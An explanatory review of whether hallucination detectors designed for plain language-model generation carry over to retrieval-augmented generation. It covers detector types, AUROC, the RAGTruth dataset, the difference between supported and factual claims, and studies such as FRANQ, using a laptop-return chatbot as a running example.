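# Whether Hallucination Detectors Built for Plain Language-Model Generation Work in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

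## Plain generation, retrieval and what detectors measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Its text is just as fluent when it is wrong, and a false or unsupported claim in it is called a hallucination. A hallucination detector scores each answer, with a higher score meaning that the answer is more likely to contain such a claim, so that a person or another program can check the answer or hold it back. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) observes that most research concerns departures from what a model learned in training. Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, adds the best matches to the question, and asks the model for an answer based on them. A detector that catches the first kind of error may not catch errors in these answers, because the documents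 change both what the model writes and what counts as an error.

### Answering from memory and answering from documents

Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's chatbot how long she has to return a laptop. The language model behind the chatbot splits her question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

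In plain generation, only the question and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, go into this loop. If the shop used to allow 14 days, and that rule appeared often enough in the training data, the model will likely answer "14 days". The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, or memory for short.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the language model generates text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and a system with two parts, a retriever and a generator. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of at most 100 words and computed a vector for each. The retriever computed a vector for each question and fetched the handful of chunks whose vectors matched it best. The generator, a model with 400 million parameters,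 then processed the question joined to each chunk separately, and the system combined the resulting probabilities to produce an answer. In the simpler form common today, software puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt with an instruction to answer from them.

In the laptop case, the search finds the shop's current policy page, which allows 30 days. The prompt now contains that page, the instruction and the customer's question. The model runs the same loop with the same weights, but the most probable answer is now "30 days". Ridder and Schilling call information that reaches the model through the prompt "contextual knowledge".

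Lewis and colleagues tested how much the retrieved documents affect their system's answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date and the same model weights. With the matching copy, the system named the right person about 70% of the time. With the 2018 copy it named the 2016 office-holder in 12% of cases, and with the 2016 copy it named the 2018 office-holder in 4%.

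Models still use their memory when they are given retrieved text. On one set of questions, the same system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer. When memory and document conflict, the answer depends on the model and on how the prompt is written. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, giving them a single sentence that contradicted a known fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Smaller open models vary far more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar test on 31 open models with at most 32 billion parameters and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift a model's reliance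 on memory by 80 percentage points or more. So the chatbot can still answer "14 days" with the right page in its prompt. This is probably rare with a recent model and one clear document, but most of the experiments on detectors used older and smaller generators.

### Supported and factual

A claim is supported, or faithful, if it follows from the retrieved documents, and factual if it is true. "30 days" is supported by the policy page and is factual if the page is up to date, but it could be false if the page is outdated. "14 days" is unsupported and, in this example, also false.

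Studies define hallucination differently. The survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input or the instructions. Ridder and Schilling instead classify hallucinations by the source that fails to support them. An open-domain hallucination has no basis in the training data and a closed-domain one has no basis in the prompt, whether or not the statement is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the same question yields a different answer on another run. A chatbot that wrongly answers "14 days" every time is not confabulating, so a method built to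 find confabulations can't be expected to flag it. Interpreting a detector's result therefore requires knowing which of these errors its test set labelled.

### Four kinds of signal

Uncertainty scores rest on the idea that a model's probabilities spread out when it is guessing. The simplest kind averages the negative logarithm of each token's probability over the answer:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

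Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of this average. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten samples are "14 days" and three are "30 days", the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero. Scores of this type need token probabilities, although Farquhar and colleagues also describe a variant that only counts samples, as in this example, and so needs only the text.

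Consistency checks compare the answer with other text. SelfCheckGPT, one of the best-known, draws further answers to the same prompt and measures whether they agree with the original. A document checker is a model trained to compare the answer with the retrieved document instead, for example to judge whether the policy page supports "14 days". Both methods need only text. Consistency checks overlap with uncertainty scores, since Farquhar and colleagues describe semantic entropy, an uncertainty score, as a kind of consistency check.

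Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal states, using answers that people or another model have labelled as hallucinated or sound. Ridder and Schilling, for instance, recorded vectors from a middle layer and the final layer at the last token of each sentence, and trained a four-layer network to predict the probability of hallucination from one such vector. Probes require access to the model's full weights as well as the labels.

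Attributions estimate how much each input token contributed to each output token. In the laptop example, an attribution would indicate whether the "30" in the answer came from the policy page or elsewhere. Some methods compute this from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Others use attention, the numbers by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Lookback Lens, which Alansari and Luqman describe, takes the ratio between attention to the prompt and attention to the text already generated. Attributions also need the full weights. They are mostly useful with retrieval, because plain generation has no document to trace an answer back to.

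The choice of detector depends partly on how much access the generator allows. Ridder and Schilling distinguish black-box methods (text only), gray-box methods (token probabilities) and white-box methods (internal states). *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercial services return text with, at most, the probabilities of its tokens. Since a closed generator's internal states are unavailable, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) passes the documents, the question and the finished answer through a second, open model and trains a probe on that observer model's states. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) explains that this can work because hallucination depends on how well the answer matches its source, whichever model wrote it. This reasoning assumes that the prompt contains a source.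 In plain generation, an observer model can check the answer only against what it learned in training.

### How AUROC scores a detector

Most studies report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one.

For example, a detector might give two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three sound answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one makes six pairs. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

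AUROC does not depend on the threshold, the score above which a system flags an answer. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector above flags both hallucinated answers and one sound one. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it catches, is 1.0, and its precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 0.67. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags only one hallucinated answer and the same sound one, so F1 falls to 0.5, while AUROC remains 0.83.

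### Three senses of transfer

To ask whether a detector "transfers" to RAG is to ask one of three things, and the answers can differ.

Method transfer means that researchers repeat the same procedure on answers generated from documents. They recompute the same formula, or train a new probe on new labels, and measure the AUROC. Qiao and colleagues computed one set of scores on two question datasets without passages, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and on two where the prompt contained a passage, SQuAD and CoQA. The passages came with the datasets, so no search step could go wrong. An answer counted as wrong when its meaning differed too much from the reference. For Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA but 0.39 on SQuAD, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

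Detector transfer means using a trained detector in a new setting without changing its parameters. This is a harder test, since the detector may have learned patterns that hold only in the setting where it was trained. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study in which three kinds of trained detector did well on the model that supplied their training data but fell to nearly random accuracy on the other models, although all three models had about 8 billion parameters and vectors of the same size. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe as a baseline for semantic entropy, and it performed worse on question sets other than the one it was trained on. Neither experiment moved a detector from plain generation to RAG, but both show that even small changes in setting can lower a detector's performance.

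Threshold transfer means keeping the same threshold as well as the same method. Suppose a policy page in the prompt raises the probability of every word the chatbot writes, right or wrong, and all five scores from the earlier example shrink to a third. The hallucinated answers now score 0.30 and 0.17, and the sound ones 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.83 and the method transfers. The threshold does not transfer, because every score is now below the old threshold of 0.4 and no answer is flagged.

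Qiao and colleagues also measured this last kind. On each of the four collections, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, then applied it unchanged to the other three. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed. Guessing would give 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 64.5%, and their own score, based on the two neighbouring words with the lowest average probability, averaged 69.3%. Neither is high enough to rely on without checking. Only four of the twelve transfers between collections go from questions without passages to questions with them, so the averages understate or overstate the effect of adding documents by an unknown amount.

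Which sense matters depends on whether the operator has labelled data. An operator with a few hundred labelled answers from its own chatbot can train a new probe and set a new threshold, so it only needs the method to transfer. An operator with no labels has to use someone else's threshold. Because the literature mostly reports AUROC, it is much more useful to operators with labels.

### RAGTruth

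Many of the experiments on detectors in RAG use RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 labelled responses. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,965 prompts, each containing source text, and collected one response per prompt from each of six generators: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The prompts cover three tasks. In question answering, the model gets an everyday question and three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it writes an overview of a restaurant or bar from a table-like record and some customer reviews. In summarization, it gets a news article. Only question answering resembles the laptop case. The other two tasks put a source in the prompt without searching for it, and RAGTruth counts them as RAG in that looser sense.

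Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in every response, and responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. The two agreed on whether there was any hallucination in 91.8% of responses, and on 78.8% of the marked passages. They classified each error as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition to it, and as evident or subtle. For example, one response about preparing for an ultrasound recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for the best pictures, but the source gave weeks 24 to 30. The annotators marked this as an evident conflict. An answer of "14 days" when the shop's policy allows 30 would get the same label, and an invented promise of free return shipping would be an evident baseless addition.

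These labels record whether the source supports a response, not whether the response is true. A response that adds a detail missing from the source, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, counts as a hallucination even though the detail may well be true. Niu and colleagues marked such additions separately so that other researchers can treat them differently.

| Task | Responses | Share with a hallucination |
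|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text writing | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarization, CNN/Daily Mail articles | 3,768 | 30.9% |
| Summarization, recent news | 1,890 | 27.6% |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% |

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 of the prompts for testing, 150 from each task. RAGTruth has weaknesses as a test, some of which let a detector score well without comparing the answer with its source. A detector's score also mostly measures how well it catches the mistakes of open models from 2023, because the four open models produced nearly nine in ten of the hallucinated responses. GPT-4 hallucinated in about 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct in about 66%.

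## Three answers to whether detectors carry over

Researchers have given three answers to whether detectors carry over from plain generation to RAG. Some work supports the view that they do, because a model that fabricates is uncertain, or in a recognisable internal state, whatever the prompt contains. Other researchers say they do not, because an error in RAG is a mismatch between the answer and the documents, which older detectors do not measure. A third group thinks it is too early to tell, because part of the detectors' reported accuracy comes from shortcuts in the test data. Most authors argue for only part of one answer, and some hold views that fit two.

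### The case that detectors carry over

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that to predict text well, a model must represent somewhere in its internal states whether the preceding statement was true. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is a remark that people used to believe this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", the text more likely moves on to other planets. Their probe, SAPLMA, is trained on statements labelled true or false to extract this information from the internal states.

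They also explain how a model could write a statement that its own internal states indicate is false. The model produces one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones, so once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few endings would make the sentence true.

Farquhar and colleagues argue instead from the principle that a model is uncertain when its output is going to be arbitrary. Software can compute semantic entropy, their measure of this uncertainty, just as well when the prompt includes the electronics shop's policy page as when it contains only a question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure and tested it on trivia questions without a passage and on questions with one.

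Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that fabricates is in a condition that an observer can measure. Either it is uncertain what to answer (Farquhar and colleagues) or its internal states represent the statement as false (Azaria and Mitchell).
2. The measurement does not depend on the subject or the task. Farquhar and colleagues write that their method "robustly generalizes to new tasks not seen before", and Azaria and Mitchell always tested their probe on a topic that they had left out of its training.
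3. A model that hallucinates with documents in its prompt is in the same condition as one that hallucinates from memory.
4. Therefore a detector that works in plain generation also works in RAG.

Later work on probes mostly strengthens premise 1. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) studies models whose weights are stored at reduced precision, and describes their truthfulness signal as approximately linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector largely separates true answers from false ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found an even simpler signal in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. The average vector for hallucinated answers is shifted in one direction from the average for sound answers, and when they removed that direction, their probes did no better than chance. They limit their conclusions to controlled tests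 with paired examples, and don't claim that the direction is the same in every setting, though such a simple signal might raise that hope.

The argument depends on premise 3, which none of these authors asserts. Azaria and Mitchell note that most work on hallucination judges an output against a given input, such as the article that a model is summarizing. They study what they call "a different problem", whether a statement is true independent of any input, and they required their test statements to rest on information in the model's training data. Farquhar and colleagues withheld passages from the models even when a dataset included them, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

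In the laptop example, premise 3 holds for some errors and probably fails for others. If the search returns a page that doesn't mention laptops, the chatbot has to guess, so its answers vary from run to run and semantic entropy is high, just as in plain generation. If the right page is in the prompt but the chatbot repeats the old 14-day rule on every run, the answer is not arbitrary, so semantic entropy misses the error. SAPLMA might not help either, since "14 days" was true in the training data and the internal states could well represent it as true. The strength of this argument depends on how common each kind of error is.

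### The case that RAG needs its own detectors

Judging an output against a source is older than RAG. Azaria and Mitchell describe a detector for machine translation, by Dale and colleagues (2022), that estimated how much the source sentence contributed to the translation and treated a low contribution as a sign of hallucination. Several groups have since applied the same idea to retrieved documents. Their argument has three premises:

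1. A hallucination in RAG is a mismatch between the answer and the documents. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, use the term "RAG hallucination" for statements that the retrieved text contradicts or fails to support, even though the text is accurate and relevant. For Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LRP4RAG*, hallucinations arise when the answer is inconsistent with the retrieved context.
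2. The mismatch comes from the way the model used the documents while writing.
3. Older signals do not isolate this use, so they cannot reliably detect the mismatch.
4. Therefore RAG needs detectors that measure how the answer depends on the documents.

The authors fill in premise 2 differently. Sun and colleagues conclude that some later parts of the network add too much parametric knowledge, while the model loses information that other parts had copied from the documents. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, state a similar idea as a conjecture. Let $q$ be the question, $d$ the documents and $a$ the answer, and let $\mathcal{I}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ be signals of how much the model used its memory and the documents. If the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient, the answer is more likely to be a hallucination when

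$$\mathcal{I}(a\mid q,d) \gg \mathcal{E}(a\mid q,d).$$

They have in mind cases like an answer of "14 days" when the current policy page is in the prompt. Hu and colleagues put less weight on memory. One cause they name is a context so long that the model fails to find the relevant part. Another is a mismatch between the passage the model picks when asked for the most relevant one and the passage that contributed most to its answer, according to their attribution method.

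For premise 3, Sun and colleagues sort older detectors into three groups. The first uses the model's internal states, which the documents have already altered, so the contribution of memory is hard to isolate. The second compares the answer with the documents, but memory has shaped the answer too. The third, uncertainty and sampling methods, combines both influences into a single number. For example, a chatbot might give "30" a probability of 0.9 because that figure is on the page, in its memory, or both, and the probability doesn't show which. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) argue more simply, in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, that traditional methods often don't consider how the answer relates to its context.

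The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is open to an objection. Separating memory from documents matters for explaining an error, but a detector only has to predict it. A document checker can detect that "14 days" contradicts the policy page without tracing where "14" came from. A probe might also pick up the failure indirectly, because the internal states it uses partly result from the model's attention to the documents. LRP4RAG is also hard to classify as an old or new method. One version trains a classifier on attributions. The other uses attributions to cut the context down to its most relevant parts, then asks a language model whether those parts are consistent with the answer, which is a consistency check against the documents.

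Premise 2 needs separate evidence. Yeh and colleagues criticize earlier work, including ReDeEP, for showing that its scores correlate with hallucination without validating that they reflect the use of memory and documents. If a score predicts hallucinations for some other reason, its success is little evidence about the cause. The argument also assumes that the retrieved documents are accurate. If the policy page is out of date and the model correctly answers "30 days" from memory, heavy use of memory indicates that the page doesn't support the answer, but not that the answer is false.

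Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how an uncertainty score should change when software adds a document to the prompt. If the chatbot would have answered "30 days" anyway and the page confirms it, uncertainty should fall. If it still answers "14 days" although the page contradicts this, uncertainty should rise. If the page is about something else and the answer stays the same, uncertainty should hardly change. They add two similar rules for cases where the document changes the answer, and find that no existing method they tested satisfies all five.

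They therefore call for a "methodological departure". Yet they say that existing scores can be used in RAG once a coefficient derived from the rules corrects them, which is closer to repairing the old detectors than to replacing them. Their target also differs from Sun's, because they want a score to predict whether an answer is correct. They assume that the documents are trustworthy and don't contradict one another, so an answer that contradicts them is also false. This mostly removes the difference between supported and factual, though that difference may remain in a deployed system.

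### The case that the question is still open

Both arguments above rely on test results. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, doubt that the results show what they seem to. Their main example is RAGTruth, where data-to-text responses contain hallucinations far more often than responses to its other tasks. They wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others. It doesn't use the content of the answer, yet it does about as well as ReDeEP and SAPLMA on the pooled test set.

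Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found another shortcut in several popular collections, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA. In these collections the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one side by side. Differences in wording can then give away the label, and a detector can score well without using any sign that the model was fabricating. The sceptical argument is:

1. The evidence that detectors carry over, and the evidence that RAG-specific detectors do better, consists largely of benchmark scores.
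2. Widely used benchmarks contain features that predict the label but have nothing to do with hallucination.
3. Detectors owe much of their scores to these features.
4. Therefore the scores do not yet settle whether detectors carry over.

The doubt extends to plain generation. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to the level of guessing. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also tests SAPLMA-type classifiers on altered versions of true and false statements and concludes, in its subtitle, that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance".

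The argument here depends on premise 3. A crude rule that matches a detector's score proves that a shortcut exists, but the detector may have got its score in some other way. Dubanowska and colleagues also showed that a simple probe can identify the data-to-text task from internal states, and that detectors generally did worse within single tasks and close to guessing on data unlike their training data. These results make premise 3 plausible, but transfer could also be poor because each dataset has a real hallucination signal that points in a different direction.

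Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who are among the sceptics, found that two supervised probes, SAPLMA and one of their own, still worked on a collection whose prompts contain no answers, but they found nothing that beat guessing on RAGTruth. However, *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting hallucinations in RAG, reports probes that do well on each RAGTruth task separately. A detector can't exploit differences between tasks when the test contains only one. If the *SIRIN* result holds up, task type therefore cannot fully explain the probes' success, though other shortcuts could still contribute.

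Dubanowska and colleagues' doubts concern detectors that use a model's internals. They write that the problem of measuring hallucinations in general with these detectors "remains open", and they advise researchers to study narrower errors, for example by testing whether a model knows a given entity. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) focuses on how detectors are tested. It calls for human-verified test labels and training labels with realistic mistakes, and it introduces a RAG-based benchmark.

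### A partial overlap

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) take a position between the first two answers. They trained a language model and a small hallucination classifier together on answers written from documents, then tested the classifier on questions with and without documents. They conclude that the signals of hallucination in the two settings overlap but are not identical, and that a detector still depends to some degree on where the model's knowledge comes from.

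This only partly supports premise 3 of the case for carry-over. Their detector also moved from documents to no documents, while a detector trained in plain generation has to move the other way. They built the training questions from facts more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not answer from memory. This gives clean labels but leaves out the direct conflicts between memory and documents that are central to ReDeEP and LUMINA.

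### Where the answers part

The evidence has to decide these points:

1. Do the two settings contain the same error? Carry-over requires unsupported claims to come with the same uncertainty, or the same internal state, as false claims from memory. If most errors in RAG are confident departures from a clear document, uncertainty scores will miss them.
2. How much accuracy remains when a test removes the shortcuts? If very little remains in either setting, high scores are weak evidence for anything else on this list.
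3. Do uncertainty scores still rank wrong answers above right ones once documents are in the prompt? If they do so only after a correction that takes account of the documents, both sides can claim some support.
4. Is it better to compare an answer with the documents or with other samples from the same model? A model can repeat the same unsupported claim in every sample, but a document checker can misjudge a correct paraphrase.
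5. Does a probe trained in plain generation work in RAG unchanged, or only after retraining on new labels? Success after retraining shows that internal states are informative in both settings, but not that they contain the same signal.
6. Do measures of document use improve on a simple probe or a document checker when all of them score the same answers? The case for separate detectors is weak if they don't.
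7. Does too much reliance on memory cause most unsupported answers? Long contexts and misread passages are the obvious alternatives, and a detector built around memory may not catch the errors they produce.

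## Whether the two settings contain the same error

In plain generation, the error is a false answer. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024), a survey, describes factuality in this setting as a direct measure of the model's own knowledge. When the prompt includes documents, an answer can also be unsupported by them. A detector built to find false claims from memory is therefore useful in RAG only if the operator needs to find such claims there.

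### Four combinations

Suppose the shop's website still hosts the old 14-day policy page alongside the current one, so the search may retrieve either. The table shows how two ideal detectors would behave. The truth detector flags exactly the false answers, and the support detector flags exactly the unsupported ones.

| Combination | Retrieved page | Answer | Truth detector | Support detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
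| Supported and true | Current (30 days) | "30 days" | Passes | Passes |
| Supported but false | Old (14 days) | "14 days" | Flags | Passes |
| Unsupported but true | Old (14 days) | "30 days" | Passes | Flags |
| Unsupported and false | Current (30 days) | "14 days" | Flags | Flags |

The detectors disagree whenever the search retrieves the old page. If the chatbot repeats that page's "14 days", it has followed its instructions and the search is at fault. This error doesn't occur in plain generation. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that models become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not they are true, so uncertainty scores will probably miss the error. Some tests count this kind of answer as correct. FaithEval, a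 test set by Ming and colleagues (2024), includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and *HalluLens* (2025) explains that a model should answer these in line with the passage.

If the chatbot instead answers "30 days" from memory while the old page is in the prompt, a support detector flags a correct answer. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled the claims in a set of long answers for both truth and support. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 62.6% of the claims were unsupported, but only 5.8% were false. Even a perfect support detector would be a poor way to find the false claims, since fewer than one in ten of the claims it flagged would be false. The prompt inflated this gap by asking for as many claims from the model's own knowledge as from the documents. A chatbot told to answer only from the policy page should make far fewer unsupported claims.

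### When the documents lack the answer

Labelling is harder if the search returns a page that covers phones but not laptops. Under the support definition, "30 days" and "14 days" are both hallucinations, and only a reply like "I don't know" is sound. FaithEval follows this rule. According to *Thomson* (2026), FaithEval has 2,400 questions whose passage is relevant but lacks a necessary detail, and the expected answer is "unknown". For example, one question is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the passage has 2009 data only for solo driving and 2015 data for carpooling.

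Under the truth definition, "30 days" is sound and "14 days" is a hallucination, whatever the page covers. "I don't know" makes no claim about returns, so it is neither true nor false. Fadeeva and colleagues exclude such replies from their tests on short questions. Excluding them is defensible but can discard a lot of data. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 56.1% of the small Llama model's answers were neither true nor false.

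Ridder and Schilling keep these replies and label them according to the prompt. "I don't know" counts as a hallucination only if the documents contain the answer. Since the same words can get opposite labels, a detector needs some indication of whether the answer was in the documents. This may be why their classifiers were more accurate when trained separately on answerable and unanswerable prompts.

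The choice of definition changes the label on many answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. They sorted questions by this criterion using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was 93% accurate on 115 examples with human labels. When the context was insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Many of these correct answers would be hallucinations under a support label. Joren and colleagues think the models mostly knew the answers from training, but some questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. Under a truth label, a lucky guess is correct in the same way as an answer the model knew.

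Models also try to answer more questions when they have documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of Joren and colleagues' questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

### When the documents contradict each other

If the search returns both the old page and the current one, the truth definition still gives a clear label, because "30 days" is true and "14 days" is false. The support definition does not, because each answer agrees with one page and conflicts with the other.

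Annotators therefore need a rule for handling conflicting pages, which Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) call a conflict policy in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that every hallucination label depends on this policy, a reference world that fixes what is true, and which parts of that world the model can see. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output is a hallucination if any of its claims is false. "14 days" is false if newer pages override older ones, but both answers are acceptable if agreement with any retrieved page is enough. An invented promise of free return shipping might be unknown rather than false under this definition, although RAGTruth's annotators would mark it as a baseless addition.

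Published tests differ on how a model should handle contradictory documents. FaithEval has 1,500 questions with such documents, and the model must report the conflict instead of picking a side. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the right response depends on why the documents disagree. If they express conflicting opinions, the model should summarize them neutrally. If one source is out of date, the model should give the newer figure and may mention the older one. So a plain "30 days" would be correct for Cattan and colleagues but wrong for FaithEval. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory documents as insufficient context, unless something in them resolves the contradiction.

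A model can score high on support and still handle these conflicts badly. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with Google Search results, and experts labelled the type of conflict in each, if any. With an ordinary prompt, models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers in which 90.5–98.5% of the factual sentences were supported, but only 59.4–68.3% of the answers handled the conflict, or lack of one, in the expected way. Some of the gap is a matter of style, such as hedging when the sources agree, but some answers are misleading. For example, when asked when a television season came out, one model gave the correct date from one source and a wrong date from another, with a citation for each.

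### FRANQ

Fadeeva and colleagues want to find false claims, but they use support as an intermediate step. Their method, FRANQ, estimates whether the documents support a claim and uses a different measure of uncertainty for each possibility. If $S$ means that the documents support the claim and $T$ that the claim is true, then

$$P(T) = P(S)\,P(T\mid S) + \bigl(1-P(S)\bigr)\,P(T\mid \text{not } S).$$

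If a claim has a 0.8 probability of being supported, and is true with probability 0.95 when supported and 0.4 when not, its overall probability of being true is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. The equation is a basic rule of probability that holds for any claim, so FRANQ's accuracy depends entirely on how well it estimates the three probabilities.

FRANQ estimates support with AlignScore, a document checker. For long answers, it scores a supported claim by the probability the model gave the claim's words with the documents in the prompt. For an unsupported claim, it removes the documents and recomputes the probability of the same words. This assumes that an unsupported claim came from the model's memory, which is wrong if the model misread a passage. For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy when the answer is supported and a related measure of disagreement among samples when it is not.

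None of these scores is the probability that a claim is true, so the main version of FRANQ uses a few hundred labelled claims to learn how to convert the scores into probabilities. It learns separate conversions for supported and unsupported claims.

To test the method on long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues took 44 of the hardest questions in RAGTruth and 32 written by GPT-4. They retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question and collected answers from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, including 1,782 from the small Llama model, and a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim for truth and support. People then rechecked every claim labelled false or unverifiable, which raised the accuracy of the labels on the Llama claims from 78% to 91%. The remaining errors could distort the results because so few claims are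 false. The tests on short answers used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

FRANQ's gains are small over the baselines, which included token probabilities, semantic entropy, AlignScore alone and a classifier trained on all the uncertainty scores. On short answers from the small Llama model, FRANQ's AUROC for finding false answers averaged 0.80, against 0.79 for semantic entropy.

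For long answers, the main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the rare false claims rank near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.06.

| Generator, long answers | FRANQ, main version | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| Falcon, 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 0.090 | 0.112 |

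A variant that learns its conversions from all claims together reached 0.150 on Gemma but did worse than the main version on the other three models. All these scores are too low for FRANQ to catch most false claims in long answers without also flagging many true ones.

FRANQ's components provide better evidence that truth and support are different targets. Among the unsupported claims of the small Llama model, the probability that the model gave a claim without seeing the documents had an AUROC of 0.67 for finding the false ones, the best of the scores tested. The same score had an AUROC of 0.27 for finding unsupported claims, much worse than guessing. A claim that the model finds likely even without the documents probably came from memory, which makes it more likely to be unsupported, but also more likely to be true than an unsupported claim that the model finds unlikely. AlignScore had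 an AUROC of 0.86 for finding unsupported claims, but only 0.48 for finding the false ones among them. The prompt that asked for claims from memory probably exaggerates the contrast, but a detector that does well on one target need not do well on the other.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested answers that are supported but false. They had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages for the short questions. AlignScore was the weakest detector, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66. The probability without the documents reached 0.80 and FRANQ 0.81. For this test, however, FRANQ used the probability without the documents for supported answers too, instead of semantic entropy. An operator would have to suspect the documents were wrong before making that change.

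### Whether the distinction is only verbal

One could object that the distinction makes no practical difference, because giving the shop's customers the wrong return period does the same harm whether the search or the model caused the error.

Truth and support are also closely related. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that whether they differ depends on what counts as the "fact". *Listen to the Context* (2025), which studies RAG for climate questions, checks both with a program that splits the answer into claims, gathers evidence, and asks a language model whether the evidence supports each claim. The program uses the retrieved passages as evidence when checking support and a knowledge base when checking truth. If the retrieved documents are trustworthy, as Soudani and colleagues assume, the two checks should mostly agree on claims the documents address.

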